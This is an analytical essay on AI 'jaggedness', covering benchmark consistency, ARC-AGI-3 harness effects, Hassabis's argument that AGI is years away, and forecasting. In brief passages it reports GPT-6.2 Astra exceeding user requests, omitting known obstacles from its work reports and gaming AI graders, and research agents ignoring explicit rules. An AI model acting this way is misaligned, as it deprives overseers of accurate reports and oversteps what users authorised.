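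METR's data were rough. Some benchmarks had no human timings, and one of METR's researchers estimated times for a mathematics contest partly from having taken it. Computer use was the only area with very short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up. Some of that weakness may also have had little to do with thinking, since one benchmark's makers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Even in software, where the data are best, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. With that much uncertainty, a twofold difference between domains would mean little, though a fiftyfold difference is much too large to fall within it.

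### One general ability or several

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Epoch can combine benchmarks into a single index. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people and proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI.

Researchers start with a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread. They then look for the hidden factor that explains the most variation in scores between models, and for further factors that explain the rest. To decide how many factors are real, they often use parallel analysis, which repeats the procedure on random numbers and keeps only the factors larger than chance would produce.

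One factor usually explains most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that it explained 90% of the differences between 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put it at almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large factor and a borderline second one. Models that scored high on the second factor were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics.

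Earlier studies disagreed more. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study of 29 models that found several factors and another that found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the differences. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that such conflicts arise partly because the tests don't cover the full range of relevant abilities. The 90% result shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. In the same paper, the correlation was only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not one of the five benchmarks behind the 90%. That correlation may rest on very few models, but including more weakly correlated pairs of benchmarks would make the general factor look weaker.

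Differences in the models' ages also inflate the general factor. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated in a school with pupils of all ages. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) initially found a single factor. After adjusting for date, it found separate factors with correlations of 0.67 and 0.72, so the abilities were closely related but distinct.

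Even a perfect general factor would not mean that models are consistent across tasks. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 100 in mathematics, and 10, 15 and 20 in running a small shop. The scores are perfectly correlated and one factor explains all the variation between models, yet every model is 80 points better at mathematics. Rescaling the benchmarks removes this difference, so the factor studies can't measure how uneven a model's abilities are. They are evidence that abilities improve together, which helps a forecaster who wants to track one number.

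### Rewording

The best-known early test of how rewording affects models is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024. They turned school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions of the same problem, and in a related test, adding one irrelevant clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. GSM-Symbolic tested more than rewording, because changing the numbers also changes the answer. Models have improved a great deal since 2024.

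*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of 15 models on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The test used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors.

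For each task, another model wrote five new versions of the instructions with the same meaning, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". The score for rewording is the success rate on the new versions divided by the original success rate, capped at 1. Scores varied widely between models, and the newest models generally did only modestly better. Oddly, most models coped well when the researchers made their tools fail or changed the format of the data, yet many did worse on reworded instructions.

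A model can score high on this measure and still answer the same question differently when it is reworded. A model that solved one half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half after rewording would score a perfect 1, because its overall success rate would not have changed.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers often report both pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all of them do. If a system succeeds 80% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@*k* matters to a mathematician who can check each proof and needs only one that works, and pass^*k* matters to an airline that lets an agent issue refunds.

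Models with the same average can behave very differently. A model that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others also averages 80%, but its pass^5 is 80% too. A user can learn which tasks not to give that model, but has to check all the work of a model that fails one time in five on every task.

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, a task's consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The scale is severe, and all the models scored low. The newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

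Their overall reliability score, which also covers rewording, faults and whether a model's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim about AI agents, and a model might do better with different supporting software. But the result suggests that raising an agent's average success rate doesn't automatically make it dependable.

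Models look more consistent on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at the same task usually all had the same outcome. The difference may come from the tasks, because a model's results are steady when a task is very easy or far too hard for it and vary when the difficulty is in between. A benchmark with many tasks near the limit of a model's ability will therefore make the model look less consistent.

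### Steadiness over a long task

A model can be equally reliable at every step and still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task requires *n* steps and the model gets each right with probability *q*. Its chance of finishing is *q*^*n*. If *q* is 99%, the model finishes 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. If *q* is 99.9%, it finishes 90% of 100-step tasks. METR and Toby Ord both raise this as a possible explanation for why longer tasks are harder.

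To test for steadiness, researchers would have to look at where in a task errors happen. In the example with *q* at 99%, a steady model that has completed 100 steps correctly should complete the next 100 correctly 37% of the time. A lower rate would mean the model gets worse as it goes on, perhaps because it loses track of earlier decisions. The success rate for whole tasks isn't enough to distinguish this decline from a constant risk of error at each step.

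MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR, tests models on much longer tasks. Models work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. The best score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is impressive for such long tasks, but we can't tell from a final score whether the models made one fatal mistake early on or gradually lost track of the task.

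A task's length matters less when longer tasks don't have more steps. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The questions are about the same length for short and long videos.

### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the information it keeps from one step to the next. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to need only basic concepts, such as objects, so that stored knowledge would help as little as possible. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike the usual definition, this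 one emphasises learning.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model solved every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it solved some levels efficiently and failed others. The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is well above average. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

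When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that tells the model what happens in the game and returns its moves. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it became too long.

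ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large when both are at maximum effort, and it is 80 points at low effort. Astra did much better with its past reasoning and no extra effort than with maximum effort and only its notes, so more reasoning before each move could not make up for losing the reasoning behind earlier moves. Keeping the past reasoning also cost less, at about $19,000 for the best score, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

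OpenAI had found the same problem in July. The standard harness at the time discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, and dropped the oldest parts of the game record once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

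### What counts as the model

A harness, the software that runs around a model, can do part of the reasoning for it, so a higher score with a better harness doesn't always mean that the model is more capable than it seemed. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had evidently supplied a strategy for the first game that Opus could not apply to the second.

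More general software can work on many games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without changes to the models. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80% and kept the better result, which raised the score a little.

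In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate. The comparison with people also supports this conclusion, since human players remember their own reasoning between moves.

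ARC Prize also has reasons to keep the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The foundation thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. A common setup is necessary for comparing models, but the best generally available setup is more useful for finding out what AI can do now. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, because even the standard harness is software with its own way of handling memory.

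Newer models have kept the gap between setups. ARC Prize released figures on 4 December, which Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's general results table. That table doesn't label the setup, but its figures for the other two models match their results with reasoning kept. Fable leads in one column and GPT-6.2 in the other, so the ranking of the models also depends on the harness.

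The same table shows that models with similar scores on one kind of puzzle can score very differently on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Different harnesses may explain some of that gap. But the older tests show the complete puzzle at the start, while ARC-AGI-3 requires the player to discover what the puzzle is, and Inkling may be much worse at that.

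### Whether models are becoming more even

No one knows whether the spread between domains is shrinking as average scores rise. Hendrycks and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow a rough comparison, but the answer changes with the measure:

- The standard deviation between the ten domains, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, rose from 27 to 31 points.
- As a share of the average score, it fell from 99% to 55%.
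- As a share of the largest standard deviation possible with that average, it barely changed, from 60% to 63%.

A two-model comparison is also very sensitive to the list of domains. The standard deviation across all ten domains increased, but it would have fallen slightly, from 26.7 to 26.2, without long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero.

Scoring every domain out of 100% can also hide differences in ability. As the average approaches 100%, the spread between domains must vanish, even if a model is a thousand times faster than people at one task and barely adequate at another. Time horizons have no maximum, and METR's comparison of them suggested that some gaps between domains were stable and others were growing. Those data are from 2025 and predate the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

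Training on a type of test can also make progress look broader than it is. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, scored 30.2% on that test in July, almost four times the previous record. It improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

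Benchmark designers can introduce the opposite bias by looking for tasks that are hard for AI but easy for people. ARC Prize does this openly, since its tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. METR left such visual puzzles out of its comparison and warned that some may not represent economically valuable work. With ARC-AGI-3 nearly solved, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If today's models fail it, their record will look more jagged even though the models haven't changed.

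## Whether inconsistency shows that AGI is far away

Since 2025, Demis Hassabis has repeatedly given AI's unevenness as a reason to think that AGI has not arrived. His argument runs through several interviews and has four premises:

1. A general intelligence performs evenly across cognitive tasks. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Hassabis said he would expect an AGI system to be "consistent across the board", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*.
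2. Today's systems don't perform evenly. They win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes fail at elementary mathematics "if you pose the question in a certain way". Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying this in New Delhi in February 2026.
3. The unevenness shows that these systems lack something. He drew this conclusion on the podcast, straight after describing the medals and the mistakes.
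4. Supplying what they lack will take years. In New Delhi, he said that developers must fix the unevenness before they reach AGI, which he put five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

If all four premises are true, AGI is still years off. The first two alone imply only that today's systems aren't AGI, which is compatible with AGI arriving next year.

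### Whether AGI has to be even

People are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless with a map. Das reports in *Modern systems good but inconsistent* that Hassabis rejected this comparison in New Delhi, saying that people "are not jagged in that way" because an expert will not get trivial problems wrong. Taken literally, that is false. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move in a match against a computer. But such lapses are famous because they are rare, and Business Standard's account of the same talk gives a more careful claim, that experts do not typically fail at simpler versions of their own problems. On that account, people and AI differ in how often they make such errors, and a handful of memorable chatbot errors can't establish that difference.

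Hassabis also complained that general models play chess at almost amateur level. Most people play no better, so this counts against AGI only if AGI must match experts. At Davos in January 2026, he set a still higher standard, which no human meets. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him as saying that AGI would need every cognitive ability humans have, including whatever let Einstein devise general relativity and Mozart and Picasso transform their arts. Hassabis added the physical skill of elite athletes, which goes beyond the usual definition of AGI.

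Whichever standard we choose, AGI requires a minimum level of ability, not equal ability at everything. A system that was a thousand times better than people at mathematics and as good as people at everything else would be extremely jagged, but it would still be AGI. The first premise should therefore say that a general intelligence has no serious weak spots, which is hard to dispute because it is nearly the definition of AGI. But this also means that the distance to AGI depends only on a model's worst abilities, not on the gap between its best and worst.

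How much a weak spot matters depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system performs at 150% of a typical adult's level in nine cognitive abilities and at 10% in the tenth. Its average is 136%, so a definition based on average performance would count it as AGI, but one based on the weakest skill, like Hassabis's, would not. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the system could pass if the tenth ability is essential to 30% of work by value, but would fail if it is essential to 60%. The system could also come to qualify under the charter without improving, if employers reorganised jobs so that fewer of them needed the tenth ability.

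### Elementary errors in late 2026

The contrast Hassabis drew between AI's olympiad medals and its simple mistakes has since changed. In 2025, he said a true AGI system could not get high-school mathematics or simple counting wrong, according to Analytics India Magazine. In the spring of 2026, he was still saying that models could fail at "quite elementary things" when someone phrased a question slightly differently, The Decoder reports. Both statements predate GPT-6 Astra, and AI's best results in mathematics have since gone far beyond olympiad medals.

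Astra also did well at tasks that people find easy. Human testers solve essentially all the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it needed fewer moves than the typical tester on 96% of the levels, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. On average, it took about half as many actions per level as human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

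Other weaknesses have become more conspicuous. According to thezvi's review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and often goes beyond the original request. This is one reviewer's judgement, though most of the other feedback in the review was also negative. Altman conceded only that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models nice to work with. OpenAI's own tests partly support the critics. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

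The second premise is therefore still true, but the examples have changed, and the new failures may be harder to fix. A developer can train a model on millions of generated counting questions because the answers are known, but vague requests don't come with known answers. Misreading requests is also a better example of jaggedness than miscounting letters, because most people learn to work out what a colleague wants within weeks of starting a job, and this skill matters in nearly every job.

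### Whether one thing is missing

Hassabis has drawn the same conclusion about an earlier machine, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. In a June 2026 conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled its match against Garry Kasparov, which took place while Hassabis was a student. Kasparov impressed him more than the computer did, because the same mind that played chess could also speak five languages and drive a car. Hassabis decided that something was missing from Deep Blue, and he was right. Deep Blue combined handwritten rules with brute-force search. That approach never worked for the board game Go, where even the best players rely on patterns and intuition, so DeepMind's AlphaGo had to learn those patterns.

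Deep Blue is an imperfect precedent, though. It could only play chess, which explains why it failed at everything else. A language model can attempt almost any desk task, and its failures at particular ones can have many causes.

Some inconsistencies come from how a language model receives its input. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. If "committee" becomes two tokens, the model receives two numbers, and neither contains an *m* or a *t*. To count the letters, the model must have learned from other text how each token is spelled. A person who had only heard the word might miscount its letters too.

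Gaps in training data also cause inconsistency. On the podcast, Hassabis said that language models had learned more about the world than he expected, but that people rarely put physical experience, such as the angle of a joint or a smell, into words. Poor tools can also make a model look weak, as the standard software did with Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Hassabis accepts much of this. According to Versolexis, he mentioned letter counting himself, along with the way a system takes in an image, and said developers could fix each such problem "and then you can see what's left". That is a sensible test, and his third premise is then a prediction that something substantial will be left.

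If the errors come from one missing ability, one advance should reduce many kinds of error at once, including some that nobody was working on, whereas if they come from many separate faults, each repair will help only with its own kind. The ARC-AGI-3 result fits both accounts. The software change was small, which makes the original failure look like a bug. But it gave the model a better memory of what it had done, and memory is one of the abilities that Hassabis says AI lacks.

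The flaws in the two research papers that AI agents wrote for Normal Tech's experiment are harder to explain as bugs. The agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and those reviews found many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents added caveats but continued in unpromising directions. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. Since they already had information about what was wrong, sharper perception or more facts would not obviously have helped. This is only a hint, from two papers, that AI lacks something more general, which the researchers call judgement.

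### How long a repair would take

Even if something is missing, we can't infer how far away AGI is until we know what it is. Two precedents from Hassabis's career took very different amounts of time. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, so supplying what Deep Blue lacked took 19 years. DeepMind then started trying to predict the shapes of proteins. By Hassabis's account, most people thought that the necessary data and methods were at least 10 or 20 years away. According to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, DeepMind effectively solved the problem in 2020, after about four years.

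In these interviews Hassabis gives dates for AGI but doesn't separately estimate when models will become consistent. He came closest on the podcast, when he said that models did not yet use their reasoning time consistently well and were perhaps halfway there. The remaining half could take one year or ten.

Hassabis used to say AGI was five to ten years away and now says two to three, although he still lists consistency as a gap. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to the progress of autonomous agents. If the same gap is compatible with a wait of ten years and a wait of two, his estimate must depend on other evidence. He may reasonably have shortened it because he has seen the gap shrink, but then the evidence for the date is how fast AI is becoming more consistent, and the fact that it is still inconsistent adds little.

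Marcus prefers the slower forecast that Hassabis gave at Davos and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade. He endorses that forecast because the Davos definition requires abilities such as inventing a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. His conclusion therefore depends much more on how demanding that definition is than on chatbots' elementary mistakes.

### Work made of linked steps

A better argument from inconsistency to a late date is that many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed, so a system that is excellent at most of them can still fail at the job. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Coey applies it to AI in *On Jaggedness*. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a low chance at one step is enough to make the whole job likely to fail.

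AI research is the most important case, because many forecasts of AGI depend on automating it. In September, OpenAI wrote that a failure at any part of the research process can hold up the entire loop. In its November report, it described AI's help with research as "jagged". The table combines success rates from that report with figures from iXBT and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

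| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These categories overlap, and people wouldn't find them all equally hard, so part of the spread may come from ordinary differences in difficulty. The rates also cover only the tasks researchers choose to give the agents. According to OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output as of August, so agents may have weaknesses that hardly show up in the table.

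Suppose a small project requires an agent to build a training environment, launch a run, monitor it, analyse the results and write them up. The agent's success rates on these five steps average 54%, but if failures are independent, it completes the project only 3% of the time. That would rise to 4% if it monitored runs perfectly, and to almost 9% if it built environments as successfully as it now monitors runs. If a person took over the two weakest steps, the agent would complete all three remaining steps 32% of the time.

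The weakest skill also limits speed. If each of the five steps takes a person eight hours and AI cuts four of them to one hour each, the project takes 12 hours instead of 40. Even if AI did those four steps instantly, the project would still take eight. OpenAI expects that in its own work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

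Having good ideas seems to be one of those tasks. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. iXBT reports that staff also consider themselves better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted that people would stay better at choosing ideas for long.

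Coey has a good reply to the O-ring argument. Today's jobs bundle tasks in ways that suited an economy without AI, and employers have a strong incentive to unbundle them. They can build new sequences from the steps that AI does well and leave the other steps to people. OpenAI's researchers already value their agents highly. In a survey, their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

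Unbundling could make an uneven AI enormously useful without fixing its weak spot. A system that needs someone else to do the hard step isn't AGI, however much money it makes. The O-ring argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect AGI to arrive late than to expect AI's economic effects to arrive late.

### The mathematics results

AI has had its greatest successes in mathematics, a field that seems badly suited to an inconsistent system because one false step can ruin a proof. After the Navier–Stokes result in September, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November. The proof came via Claude, according to thezvi, and is written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

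AI escapes the O-ring problem in large part because its work can be checked. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting them all right is about one in 38,000. With a checker that catches every false step, and five independent attempts at each step, the chance rises to 99.9%, even though the model still gets 10% of its attempts wrong.

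Few jobs have such a checker. If a building inspector misjudges a crack, the owner may not find out for years. Even in mathematics, the software can't show whether a valid step leads anywhere useful, so a model also needs a kind of judgement to choose a route. Easy checking also can't fully explain AI's strengths, because OpenAI's agents do worst on the code that serves models to users, even though engineers can test it.

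Hassabis discounted results like these in advance. At Davos, he said that AI was far from true invention no matter how many Erdős problems (open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) it solved. In New Delhi, he said that finding the right question was harder than proving a conjecture. By this standard, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fall short, because someone else posed the question. The distinction is not always clear, since a proof can require concepts as original as the conjecture. Very few mathematicians ever meet this standard either.

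The results undermine a common inference from simple errors, because elementary mistakes in mathematics turned out to be a poor guide to how far AI could go in the subject. In 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that a model that made mistakes in school mathematics had won its olympiad medal by some shallow method and would soon get stuck, but that suspicion was wrong.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about other subjects. They improved an ability that was already among AI's best, which widened the gap with its weakest abilities but brought those no closer to human level. When Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess, long a symbol of human intellect, it would have been a mistake to expect general intelligence soon afterwards. Today's models are far more general than Deep Blue, but we know this from evidence other than the proofs. The mathematics matters more for AGI if the same skills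 help AI do AI research.

### Whether an uneven AI could repair itself

An inconsistent AI could still help make AI more consistent. To remove a weakness, researchers have to find it, build training tasks with a way to score them, train the model, and check that the fix didn't make the model worse at other tasks. If AI could do most of that work, even a very inconsistent system could lose its weaknesses quickly, and its inconsistency a year earlier wouldn't have meant that AGI was far away.

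In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari points out that a model needn't outperform people at every task to be consequential, and reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks future systems could increasingly drive their own development. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

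AI is weak at some of the skills needed to repair its weaknesses. Developers train weaknesses away in environments built for training and testing models, but OpenAI's agents succeed at only 29% of attempts to build such environments. Deciding which weakness matters, or noticing that a repair is superficial, takes the judgement that Normal Tech's agents lacked. thezvi also found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. A model like that could easily produce a repair that passes the test without fixing the weakness.

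This is a serious problem for the idea that AI could repair itself alone, but the objection to Hassabis doesn't depend on that idea. People can choose the targets and judge the results while agents do the rest. Suppose people working without AI would need six years to remove every weakness that separates today's systems from AGI. If AI doubled their pace, they would need three years, or less if AI's help improved along the way.

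The steps that people still have to do limit how much faster the work can go. The linked-steps argument and the self-repair objection therefore both depend on how quickly agents improve at the kinds of research they now do worst. According to TechRadar, the rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover August to October 2026, too short a period to show whether the weak categories are catching up. Codex has been credited with some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is an early sign that at least one of those categories may be.

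### How much a simple error should change a forecast

Simple errors are some evidence that AGI is far away, and a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong that evidence is. Suppose the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near (within five years) or far, and that the chance of still seeing simple errors now is 60% if AGI is near and 90% if it is far. In 100 near worlds and 100 far worlds, simple errors would occur in 60 of the near ones and 90 of the far ones. AGI is near in 60 of those 150 worlds, so seeing simple errors lowers the forecaster's probability that AGI is near from 50% to 40%.

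The errors have lowered the forecast from 50% to 40%, a real but small change. To lower it from 50% to 10%, they would have to be nine times as likely when AGI is far away as when it is near. That would be plausible if AI became free of simple errors many years before AGI. If developers instead remove the last weaknesses shortly before AGI, as the self-repair objection suggests, simple errors would remain common until then.

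The table applies the same calculation to other observations. All the probabilities are made up.

| Observation | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if AGI is far | Forecast moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models still make simple errors | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Someone posts an embarrassing error online | 99% | 100% | just under 50% |
| The rate of simple errors halves in a year | 70% | 35% | 67% |
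| Models no longer make simple errors | 40% | 10% | 80% |

An embarrassing error posted online is almost no evidence that AGI is far away, because people look for such errors and share them. A model that answered a billion elementary questions and got one in a million wrong would still make a thousand mistakes. Forecasters also shouldn't count each error separately. Treating five errors as independent evidence would lower the forecast from 50% to 12%, but errors by the same model often have the same cause, so the fifth adds little to the first.

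The calculation should also include the medals and proofs. If AI was twice as likely to solve famous open problems by now in worlds where AGI is near as in worlds where it is far, the forecast would go back up from 40% to 57%. This assumes that the proofs and the errors are independent within each kind of world. Hassabis's second premise therefore contains evidence for both near and far AGI, but he uses only the errors in his argument.

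Growing consistency would be stronger evidence than continuing inconsistency. With the same starting assumptions, an end to simple errors would raise the forecast by 30 points, while their presence lowers it by 10. Simple errors are more likely than not whether AGI is near or far, so a forecaster learns little from seeing them. Their absence would be surprising in either case, but much more so if AGI were far away.

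Some gains in consistency would deserve less weight than others. Developers can train a model on published elementary questions, and its score will rise whether AGI is near or far. It would be much better evidence if errors fell on new questions, across weaknesses that nobody had targeted, and this would suggest the errors had a common cause. The record for 2026 is mixed. AI went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly solving it in six months, but Rabanser and colleagues found only slow gains in reliability, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have brought back an old weakness in understanding what people ask for.

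## Whether scaling current methods is enough

If AI lacks an ability that AGI requires, the date of AGI depends on what it takes to add that ability. If more compute and data are enough, the wait depends mainly on chips and money. If a new idea is also needed, the wait also depends on when someone thinks of it, which no amount of funding can guarantee.

### The three positions

Dario Amodei thinks scaling is enough. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that he still believed it. According to the hypothesis, clever techniques matter very little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as models grow, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

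Dario Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as its training tasks broaden, just as pre-training did with broader data. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. Models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the internet. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei gives a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, according to thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

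Demis Hassabis comes closest to the middle position that AGI needs scaling plus a few new ideas. In a January 2025 interview, he said that models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and that AGI was probably three to five years away (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). That is enough time to extend today's systems but hardly enough to replace them. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that AGI was a decade away, but he also called the remaining problems "tractable".

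Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, falls somewhere between the middle position and outright rejection of current methods. He calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", a remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called a very fundamental problem.

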